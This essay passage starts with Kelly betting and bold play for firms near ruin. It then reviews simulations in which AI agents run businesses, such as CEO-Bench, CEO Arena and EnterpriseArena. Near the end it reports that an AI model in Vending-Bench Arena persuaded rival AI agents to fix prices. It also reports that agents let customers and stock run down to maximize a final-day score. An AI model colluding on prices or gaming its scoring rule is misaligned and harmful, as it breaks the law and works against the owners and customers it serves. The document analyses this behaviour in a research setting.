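
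Suppose each branch the example firm might open costs 100,000 dollars, with a 60 percent chance of returning 200,000 dollars and a 40 percent chance of returning nothing. The firm has 200,000 dollars, so one branch would put half its capital at risk. A firm that repeatedly staked half its capital at these odds would shrink by about 3 percent a round, even though each branch is profitable on average. Under the Kelly rule, the firm would put 40,000 dollars into such ventures, or wait until it had 500,000 dollars before opening a full-sized branch.

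Staking too much is worse than staking too little. If the true chance of success is 55 percent, a firm that believes it is 60 and stakes 20 percent does not grow. If it staked 10 percent, it would grow by 0.5 percent a round. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on sports betting, describes how Bill Benter, who bet on Hong Kong horse races with a computer model, guarded against such errors by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount. He also limited his bets because large ones moved the odds against him.

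Even the Kelly amount may be too much for a cautious owner. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average growth by its variability. By this measure, the best choice on the same 60 percent gamble is not to bet at all. An owner cannot choose between the two rules by mathematics alone, because they weigh steadiness against growth differently.

Kelly limited his rule to people who can reinvest their winnings. He imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. That gambler should pick the bet with the highest average return, because a loss this week does not reduce next week's stake. An AI whose owners take all the profit and give it the same expansion budget every year is in a similar position, as long as a failed project costs no more than the budget.

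The Kelly rule also assumes that a gambler can always bet less as his money runs out, but a firm has to pay its rent however little it has. Browne (2011), in *Survival and Growth with a Liability*, studies an investor who has to withdraw money at a fixed rate in the same way. If the example firm had 6 million dollars in the bank at 5 percent, the interest would cover its 300,000 dollars of fixed costs even if it sold nothing, and it could apply the rule to any money above the 6 million. With 200,000 dollars, it has to consider the risk of ruin before the speed of growth.

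### When a firm near ruin should gamble

Caution can be the wrong policy for a firm in serious trouble. Suppose the example firm has 100,000 dollars left and must close unless it repays a 200,000-dollar loan in full. The only ventures open to it have a 45 percent chance of doubling the money it puts in and a 55 percent chance of losing it. If it stakes everything on one venture, it has a 45 percent chance of survival. If it risks 10,000 dollars at a time until it either reaches 200,000 or runs out, its chance is 12 percent. If it risks 1,000 dollars at a time, its chance is about one in 500 million.

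Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, explains the mathematics, which comes from a book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler who makes equal small bets, with a chance *p* of winning each one, reaches the target with probability

[((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*x* − 1] / [((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*a* − 1]

where *x* is the starting sum and *a* the target, both counted in bets. Under bold play, the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Dubins and Savage proved that no strategy does better when the odds are unfair. Each unfavorable bet loses money on average, and over many small bets the luck evens out and leaves the loss. A single large bet gives luck the most room.

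The advice reverses when the odds are favorable. If each venture had a 60 percent chance of success, staking everything would save the firm 60 percent of the time, while risking $10,000 at a time would save it 98 percent of the time.

*Continuous-Time Red and Black* gives one rule for both cases, which is that the option with the highest *m*/*s*² has the best chance of reaching a goal. A smaller variance raises this ratio when *m* is positive, but a larger variance raises it when *m* is negative, by bringing it closer to zero. After the price cut, the example firm loses 20,000 dollars a year and has 200,000 in the bank, so the swings in profit that endangered it while it was profitable now improve its chance of recovering. If a machine costing 400,000 dollars would make it profitable again, the firm has a 48 percent chance of accumulating that much before it is ruined. If its profits varied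 by only 100,000 dollars a year, the chance would be 31 percent.

This is consistent with Dutta and Radner's finding that a profit maximizer avoids risk when cash is short. Their firm has projects that make money on average, so it gains by staying in business long enough to earn that money. It also has no debts due on a fixed date.

A deadline can justify large risks even when the odds are good. Suppose the firm still needs to turn 100,000 dollars into 200,000, each venture has a 60 percent chance of success, and there is time for only ten. If the firm puts 10,000 dollars into each, all ten must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.6 percent. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* shows that a player with a deadline should choose the option with both the highest volatility and the highest *m*/*s*², if there is one. Browne (1997), in *Reaching Goals by a Deadline*, finds that an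 investor's best chance of reaching a target on time comes from a plan that amounts to buying a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum or nothing. An AI told to have a certain amount by a certain day may therefore choose a plan that leaves the firm with nothing if it narrowly misses the target.

Bold play is not always best for a firm whose debt grows as it gambles, even though the growing debt might seem a reason to hurry. In *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005) imagine a man with 20,000 dollars who owes a loan shark 100,000 and whose debt rises each time he bets. They prove that bold play remains best if the bets pay even money or less and he wins at most half the time. But if a winning bet pays twice the stake, bold play is not always best when the debt grows by between 50 and 200 percent with each bet.

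Gambling for survival can also cost the lender money. If the example firm closes now, the lender recovers 100,000 dollars. If the firm stakes everything on a bet with a 45 percent chance of success, the lender recovers 90,000 dollars on average and has a 55 percent chance of recovering nothing. An AI told only to keep the company alive would take the bet. Lenders who expect this may charge more or forbid risky projects in the loan contract.

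### How the mandate changes the plan

Growth can be the wrong choice for an AI with a short mandate, even when it makes the firm safer in the long run. The table compares staying the same size with doubling in the best case, where the firm has economies of scale and independent sales.

| Chance of ruin within | Stay the same size | Double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 55% |
| 3 years | 54% | 57% |
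| 5 years | 58% | 57% |
| 10 years | 62% | 57% |
| Ever | 64% | 57% |

Most of the danger from doubling comes in the first year, when the firm has spent half its reserve and hasn't yet built up cash from its higher profits. Staying the same size is the better plan under a mandate of three years or less, and doubling is better under one of ten years. After the price cut, the two plans are equally good at about three years, although staying the same size is certain to ruin the firm eventually.

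The result changes if the mandate is to have as much cash as possible on the last day. After one year, the firm has 276,000 dollars on average if it stays the same size and 363,000 if it doubles, counting a ruined firm as having nothing. An AI that maximizes expected cash would therefore double the firm's size, though one that only had to get the firm through the year would not. The cash-maximizing AI would also let stock run down near the end, since stock doesn't count as cash.

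A mandate to hold market share can force the firm to expand even without economies of scale. Keeping up with 8 percent market growth costs it 8,000 dollars in new capacity. If the market doubles in a year, it has to spend 100,000 dollars, and its chance of ruin may rise to 89 percent.

Selling the firm may be better than any plan for running it. At 5 percent interest, the example firm's best stream of payouts is worth about 617,000 dollars to its owners, because they will probably lose the firm in a run of bad years. A buyer rich enough to absorb any losses would value an average profit of 100,000 dollars a year at 2 million dollars. Both sides gain from a sale at any price between those values, and the business becomes safer. Whether the AI has kept the company alive by selling it depends on what its owners meant by "alive."

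Closing makes sense when the firm loses money on average and the AI can't find a way to fix this. A firm that loses 20,000 dollars a year and has 200,000 in the bank can give its owners more today than it can expect to give them later. *Dividend Policy and Capital Structure of a Defaultable Firm* (2018) similarly concludes that immediate liquidation is the best plan when shareholders have neither an investment motive nor a funding motive to keep money in the firm. But an AI with a mandate to survive would run a loss-making firm until the money was gone, unless its owners had told it when to stop.

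| Mandate | When to expand | What to do otherwise | Selling or closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive forever | When expansion raises *mx*/*s*², often after saving first | Save all profits, cut costs, specialize in steadier work | Sell to a stronger owner if that counts as survival; never close |
| Survive to a date | When the higher profits can rebuild the reserve well before the date | Hold cash and make only cost cuts that pay back quickly | Sell if the buyer will keep the business going; don't close before the date |
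| Hold market share | Whenever the market grows or rivals take customers | Match price cuts and cut costs to pay for them; specialize only if share means share of a niche | Merge if the firm cannot afford to keep up |
| Maximize cash on a final day | When the expected gain by that day exceeds the cost, even if ruin becomes more likely | Make cost cuts that pay back in time, drop unprofitable lines, run down stock | Sell or close as soon as that brings in more than carrying on |

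## What AI agents have done when put in charge of a business

Researchers who test AI agents as managers usually tell them to make as much money as possible by a fixed day, and seldom tell them to keep the company alive and competitive. The deadline gives an agent little reason to protect the company's condition afterwards, so these tests are only indirect evidence of what an AI would do if told to keep a company alive.

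An AI that builds a factory its firm turns out not to need may have misjudged demand, which better forecasts would correct. The scoring rule may have rewarded size, which a different mandate would correct. Or the AI may tend to expand whatever its mandate, in which case it would need a spending limit.

Three simulations give the most detail. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 AI models run a software start-up. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight rival firms in one market. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put 11 models in charge of a lending company's finances, in a simulator called EnterpriseArena.

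| Simulation | Length | Goal or score | Firms that ran out of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 500 days | Cash on the last day | 25 of 48 |
| Yan and colleagues | 500 days | Gain in cash and resale value of stock by the last day | 16 of 216 |
| Han and colleagues | 132 months | Solvency throughout, then revenue and cash at the end | 84% |

### A start-up with no customers

In CEO-Bench, an AI runs a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, starting with $1 million and no customers. The AI sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and server capacity, and can commission market research to find new groups of customers. The run ends if the company's cash falls below zero. Each model ran the company three times.

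A company without customers earns nothing, so every sensible plan involves some expansion. The test can therefore show how well an AI expands a company, but not whether it would do so without needing to.

| AI model | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12,630,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11,314,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,399,000 | 1 of 3 |
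| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $44,000 | 0 of 3 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and each also went bankrupt at least once. The bottom three models in the table would have ranked first if the mandate had been to last 500 days, but Sol did far better at maximizing cash. Counting its two bankrupt runs as zero, it averaged about $3.8 million, more than ten times what Qwen made in its best run.

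These records are rough, because a model with a one-in-three risk of bankruptcy in each run would still survive all three runs about 30 percent of the time. Results also depend on the software that connects the model to the company. When Chen and colleagues ran Fable 5 and Sol through the commercial coding tools Claude Code and Codex, both models took fewer steps per simulated day and did worse.

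In its best run, Fable 5 drew down its reserves to expand. Spending on advertising, development and capacity reduced its cash to about 626,000 dollars by day 30, but it later earned back many times what it had spent. In another run, it went bankrupt on day 385.

In the simulation, the quality a firm needs to survive rises as competitors improve and customers come to expect more. When the firm improves its product for everyone, competitors can catch up with 20 to 50 percent of its accumulated improvement at once. Improvements for one group of customers are harder to copy. Fable 5 spent 88 percent of its development money on these targeted improvements, compared with 11 percent for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitors from a test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the task became much easier. Competition therefore forces a firm to improve,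 but customers compare its quality with their expectations, and having more customers does not in itself raise quality.

A manager that followed fixed rules beat every AI model, finishing with $15.76 million. The comparison unfairly favors the rules, because Chen and colleagues picked the best of 24 versions after trying them all under the same random conditions. The rules also used the most effective advertising channel for their customers, which the AI models had to discover.

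Under the winning rules, the firm served one of 26 customer groups, spending 6,000 dollars a day on improving the product for that group and 750 on advertising to it. It added server capacity only after usage had risen, and stopped all optional spending if cash fell to 100,000 dollars. A firm that followed demand and kept a reserve could do very well here, at least if it knew where to advertise.

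Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a firm serving all 26 groups could finish with as much as $2.2 billion. They don't claim anyone could carry out such a plan, but the estimate suggests that the scoring rule would reward much more growth than any model achieved.

### Running out of customers

Sol's best run ended with over 11 million dollars and no customers. Sol had built its customer base faster than the other leading models, then let it shrink to zero by day 420. Opus 4.8 lost all its customers around the middle of its best run. Fable 5 had fewer customers than Opus 4.8 at first, but kept its customer base into the final week.

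Sol's company never went bankrupt and would still have existed legally, but it had nobody to sell to for the last 80 days. An owner who had asked for an operating business would have been left with only the company's money.

The scoring rule explains part of this, since customers are worth nothing on day 500. Suppose it costs 100 dollars to win a customer who brings in 20 dollars a month after costs. The customer has to stay for five months to repay the advertising, so an AI that maximizes final cash should stop advertising about 150 days before the end. Existing customers are still worth keeping almost to the last day, as long as their monthly payments exceed the cost of keeping the product good enough.

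On day 469, Fable 5 planned for the end by writing a forecast that started from about 7,000 customers and cut weekly spending on operations from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. An AI told to keep the company running would have had no reason to make that cut.

The scoring rule doesn't explain Opus 4.8's behavior as well. It gave up its customers with about half the run left and finished with less than a fifth of Fable 5's cash. Chen and colleagues say it turned passive after building a cash cushion. If so, it stopped too early even for an AI that cared only about cash. Sol's decision is less clearly a mistake, because its final cash came close to Fable 5's.

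Chen and colleagues also shortened the test to 50 days, and no model they tried finished with more than the million dollars it started with. With so little time, an AI that avoided spending would have had a better chance of keeping most of its money than one that tried to build a business.

### Eight firms in one market

In CEO Arena, eight firms compete for the same customers. Each starts with $500,000 in cash, plus inventory it could resell for $16,000. Each week the managers set prices, inventory levels, marketing and development budgets, and capacity. They can see their rivals' prices but not their rivals' accounts.

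The prompt gives each AI the "sole objective" of maximizing its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, less the value it started with. It includes a warning that capacity and research projects count for nothing at the end. The score gives no credit for size or for beating rivals, so an AI has reason to expand only if it expects the extra sales to cover the cost before day 500.

In the main set of 27 markets, 145 of the 216 firms finished with less money than they started with. Sixteen went bankrupt, including nine run by Doubao Seed 1.8. Only three of the eight AI models made money on average, and a manager that followed fixed rules did better than the other five.

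Survival in this market was easy. The smallest operation costs 400 dollars a day to run, and the starting cash would cover that for 1,250 days. In eight further markets, Yan and colleagues gave one firm a manager that never changed anything. That firm survived every time, though their figures imply an average loss of about 169,000 dollars. Under the same market conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 230,000 dollars and Doubao about 442,000. An AI told only to stay in business for 500 days could have done so without changing anything.

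Firms also did not need to be large to survive in this market. The smallest operation can handle 60 units a day, and the largest can handle 200 for 1,000 dollars a day. At full capacity, running costs are 6.67 dollars a unit for the smallest and 5 dollars for the largest. The saving of 1.67 dollars is small compared with the margins on the products, which sell for 14 to 50 dollars more than they cost to buy. But a firm that builds the largest operation and sells only 60 units a day pays 16.67 dollars a unit, which is more than the margin on the cheapest product.

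### The larger firm and the smaller one

The two best models, both from OpenAI, managed their firms differently. The table gives averages over 24 runs, with the third-placed model for comparison.

| AI model | Units sold | Revenue | Marketing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23,252 | $1,461,000 | $36,000 | $117,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29,766 | $1,839,000 | $82,000 | $98,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20,954 | $1,280,000 | $85,000 | $8,000 |

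Sol sold 28 percent more than Astra and spent more than twice as much on marketing and on capacity, but it earned slightly less. The smallest operation could only just have handled Sol's average sales of about 60 units a day. Sol had some reason to build more than that, because demand varied and breakdowns become more common as a firm nears its capacity.

Astra kept comparing its stock and capacity with its sales. In one market, it canceled an expansion on day 7 because it already had room for 25 more units a day, and got back $6,600. In another, it moved to a smaller operation on day 147 because its customers didn't need the larger one. Sol expanded in one market on day 126, then downsized on days 182 and 224 as demand weakened.

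These reversals are evidence against either model having a strong tendency to expand. An AI that valued size for its own sake would have kept the capacity, or at least been slow to give it up. The reversals also show that both models sometimes bought too much at first, which cost them money even when they corrected the mistake.

Astra's advantage over Sol is not conclusive. Yan and colleagues also reran each market with the fixed-rule manager in place of one of the AI models. Sol outperformed the fixed-rule manager by 132,000 dollars and Astra did so by 116,000. Sol's larger firm may therefore have been about as good a plan as Astra's smaller one.

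The two models affected the rest of the market in opposite ways. When Astra replaced the fixed-rule manager, the other seven firms together did 350,000 dollars better. When Sol did, they did 221,000 dollars worse. Including the entrant's own gain, Astra raised the market's total by 467,000 dollars, and Sol lowered it by 90,000. (The eight firms together still lost money in every market where all the managers were AI models, so Astra only made the total loss smaller.)

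Sol took more orders than Astra, which explains some of the difference. Sol's rivals lost about $1,066,000 in revenue and cut their spending by only $882,000. Astra's rivals lost $437,000 in revenue but cut their spending by $793,000. They did better mostly because they spent less, though Yan and colleagues can't show that Astra was the reason.

One firm's expansion made its rivals poorer, which is the mechanism behind the growth view, but the effect was small. Sol cost each rival about 32,000 dollars on average, or 6 percent of what the rival started with. Doubao lost 84 percent of its starting value on average, mostly through its own decisions. In this market, a firm's own manager was a much greater danger to it than a growing competitor. Sol's effect also varied widely, raising the market's total in one of the three sets of market conditions and lowering it in the other two.

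### Growing in response to a rival

Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to acting on "grow or die". Under all three sets of market conditions, it spent more on development and research when Sol was in the market than when the fixed-rule manager took Sol's place. In one market with Sol, it forecast on day 42 that demand would pass 90 units a day, and expanded to a capacity of 135. By day 370 it had earned $307,000 more in revenue than in the matching market without Sol. But its extra spending exceeded its extra gross profit, and it went bankrupt on day 371, whereas it survived in the market without Sol.

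Sonnet's firm therefore grew larger and failed sooner. Sonnet's misjudgment of demand explains this at least as well as a tendency to expand, since it expected to fill the capacity. Sonnet also had trouble operating the system and submitted no decision in about 24 percent of its weeks. In those weeks, its old budgets stayed in force even if it could no longer afford them.

Doubao followed the prices of the firm run by DeepSeek V4 Pro and sometimes undercut them. In one market it matched a list price of 130 dollars on its most expensive product, then took 10 dollars off. Each unit cost it 85 dollars, so the discount cut its margin from 45 dollars to 35, and it needed to sell 29 percent more units to earn the same gross profit.

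Unlike the imitators in Vega-Redondo's model, Doubao could not see its rivals' profits, and the firm it chose to follow lost $159,000 on average. An AI that assumes a rival's low price is profitable can lose money by matching it.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

Some failures looked like reckless growth. On day 105 of one run, Doubao set its purchasing system to hold 10,000 units each of two products. The next day, the firm spent 469,000 dollars on stock, nearly everything it had. When it went bankrupt on day 110, it was less than a dollar short and still held stock worth 152,000 dollars at resale prices. At 60 units a day, selling 20,000 units would have taken eleven months.

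In a different run, DeepSeek V4 Pro went bankrupt after raising its daily budgets on day 35 to $75,000 for development and $63,450 for marketing. The $339,000 it had in the bank lasted three days. The tools take amounts in cents, so the model may have set the budgets 100 times too high by mistake, in which case the development budget should have been $750 a day.

Buying stock and spending on marketing both count as expansion, but the scoring rule can't explain either decision. Unsold stock fetched less than a third of its purchase price, and development had no value at the end except through sales. Incompetence is a better explanation, since a check that compared spending with the firm's cash would have been enough for either model to avoid bankruptcy without changing its goal. The simulator's check covered one-time commitments but did not guarantee that the firm could afford later purchases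 or daily budgets.

The owners of an AI-run firm could impose such a check themselves. A rule limiting each week's spending to a quarter of the firm's cash would have prevented both decisions and still allowed most ordinary purchases.

### Told to stay solvent

EnterpriseArena comes closest to giving an AI a mandate to keep a firm alive. The primary objective in its prompt is "to ensure long-term solvency" by keeping cash positive at all times. The AI acts as chief financial officer of a consumer lender that starts with $15 million. Each month it can close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for outside money, or do nothing.

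Han and colleagues give a failed run a score of zero. A surviving firm's score is its cash plus five times its last year's revenue, minus 5,000 dollars for each request for information. The score therefore rewards growth as well as survival, although the prompt they print refers only to solvency.

Only 16 percent of runs lasted the full 11 years, although the survival rates listed for each model average 19 percent. Five of the 11 models failed in every run, and most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy worsened. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest and survived in 80 percent of its runs.

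The failures that Han and colleagues describe in detail came from doing too little. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 percent of months. At the start, it calculated that growth was draining the firm's cash and wrote that survival "depends on moderating growth or raising capital soon". It then ran a forecast based on default assumptions, which showed cash rising, and dropped the idea. By month 27, it was using an old cash figure that was 3 million dollars too high, and concluded that the firm didn't need to raise more capital.

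A much larger Qwen model made many forecasts but never closed the books, and asked investors for money only when the firm had almost none left. That was too late, because new money takes one to six months to arrive. A firm with enough cash for two months has only a one-in-three chance of receiving the money in time, even if investors agree. If they agree 60 percent of the time, its chance falls to 20 percent.

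Two experienced finance professionals ran the same company, and both survived. They raised cash early, while conditions were good, and had a reserve of more than $150 million after about 20 months. Over the whole run they raised an average of $207 million, nearly 14 times what the firm started with, though their totals differed greatly.

So in this simulation, a manager who wanted to survive did need to build up cash, as the solvency view would predict for a firm facing a long slump. Hoarding had limits, since each successful sale of shares cut the next sale's chance of success by a quarter and each loan added interest to the firm's monthly costs.

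An AI told to keep a company alive might be expected to conclude that the company must grow, and Qwen3.5-9B did. In month 3 of one run, it responded to the firm's shrinking loans by writing that "we need to grow the portfolio aggressively", then asked for money. It had no control over how much the firm lent, so whatever it raised stayed in cash as a sensible reserve against losses. If it had controlled lending, it might have lent the money out just before the slump.

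A single remark from one model is weak evidence, but that model's stated goal was to stay solvent. Most of the other models had the same prompt and gathered too little cash to survive. Han and colleagues tested models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may plan further ahead. Better planning would probably lead them to raise more money, as the human experts did. That would look like a stronger desire for resources, though it would come from understanding the risk.

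### Vending machines and an office shop

A simpler business requires less planning from an AI. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, an AI runs a vending machine business for a year. Chen and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five runs. Once the model had found good suppliers, its balance rose fairly steadily because it could grow the business by restocking what had already sold.

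Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several AI models sell to the same customers and can write to one another. According to the company, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to charge the same prices for common items. The models' goal was a large bank balance, and a price agreement helped them pursue it without having to outgrow one another. Such an agreement removes much of the pressure to expand, because a firm has less need to lower its costs when its rivals have promised not to undercut it. It is also illegal for real companies in most countries. The managers in CEO Arena had no way to communicate, so they could not have made such an agreement.

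Real businesses have produced less evidence. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, under the name Project Vend. The company told Claude to make a profit and warned that the shop would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, let employees talk it into discounts, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

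Most of these were pricing mistakes. Adding the cubes to the shop's stock was a kind of expansion, but Claude bought them because customers asked for them. The trial provides little evidence about market selection, because the shop had no serious competitor and its customers worked for Anthropic, the company that made Claude.

### Separating mistakes from a taste for growth

None of these tests gave the same model the same company with different goals. CEO Arena would suit this comparison well, because a firm there can survive 500 days without doing anything. One group of firms could keep the current goal of maximizing final cash, while another could aim to still be trading on day 500, with stock and customers.

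If a model bought extra capacity only when its goal was cash, it would be responding to how it was scored. If it bought as much when its goal was survival, its private notes would help explain why. If it wrote that it expected demand to fill the new capacity, its forecast would explain the purchase, whether or not the forecast was right. But if it expanded after predicting no extra demand, it would be showing a tendency that neither its goal nor its forecasts could explain.

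Yan and colleagues have done only a small part of this. They rescored the finished runs without counting unsold stock, and all nine managers kept their rank. But the agents had made their decisions under the original rule, and the best of them, Astra, had planned for it. In one run, Astra stopped ordering stock on day 490. Over the last ten days it sold almost all its stock, finishing with 53 units on its shelves and 34,000 dollars more in cash. New stock takes five to ten days to arrive, so the business would have had almost nothing to sell if it had opened as usual on day 501.
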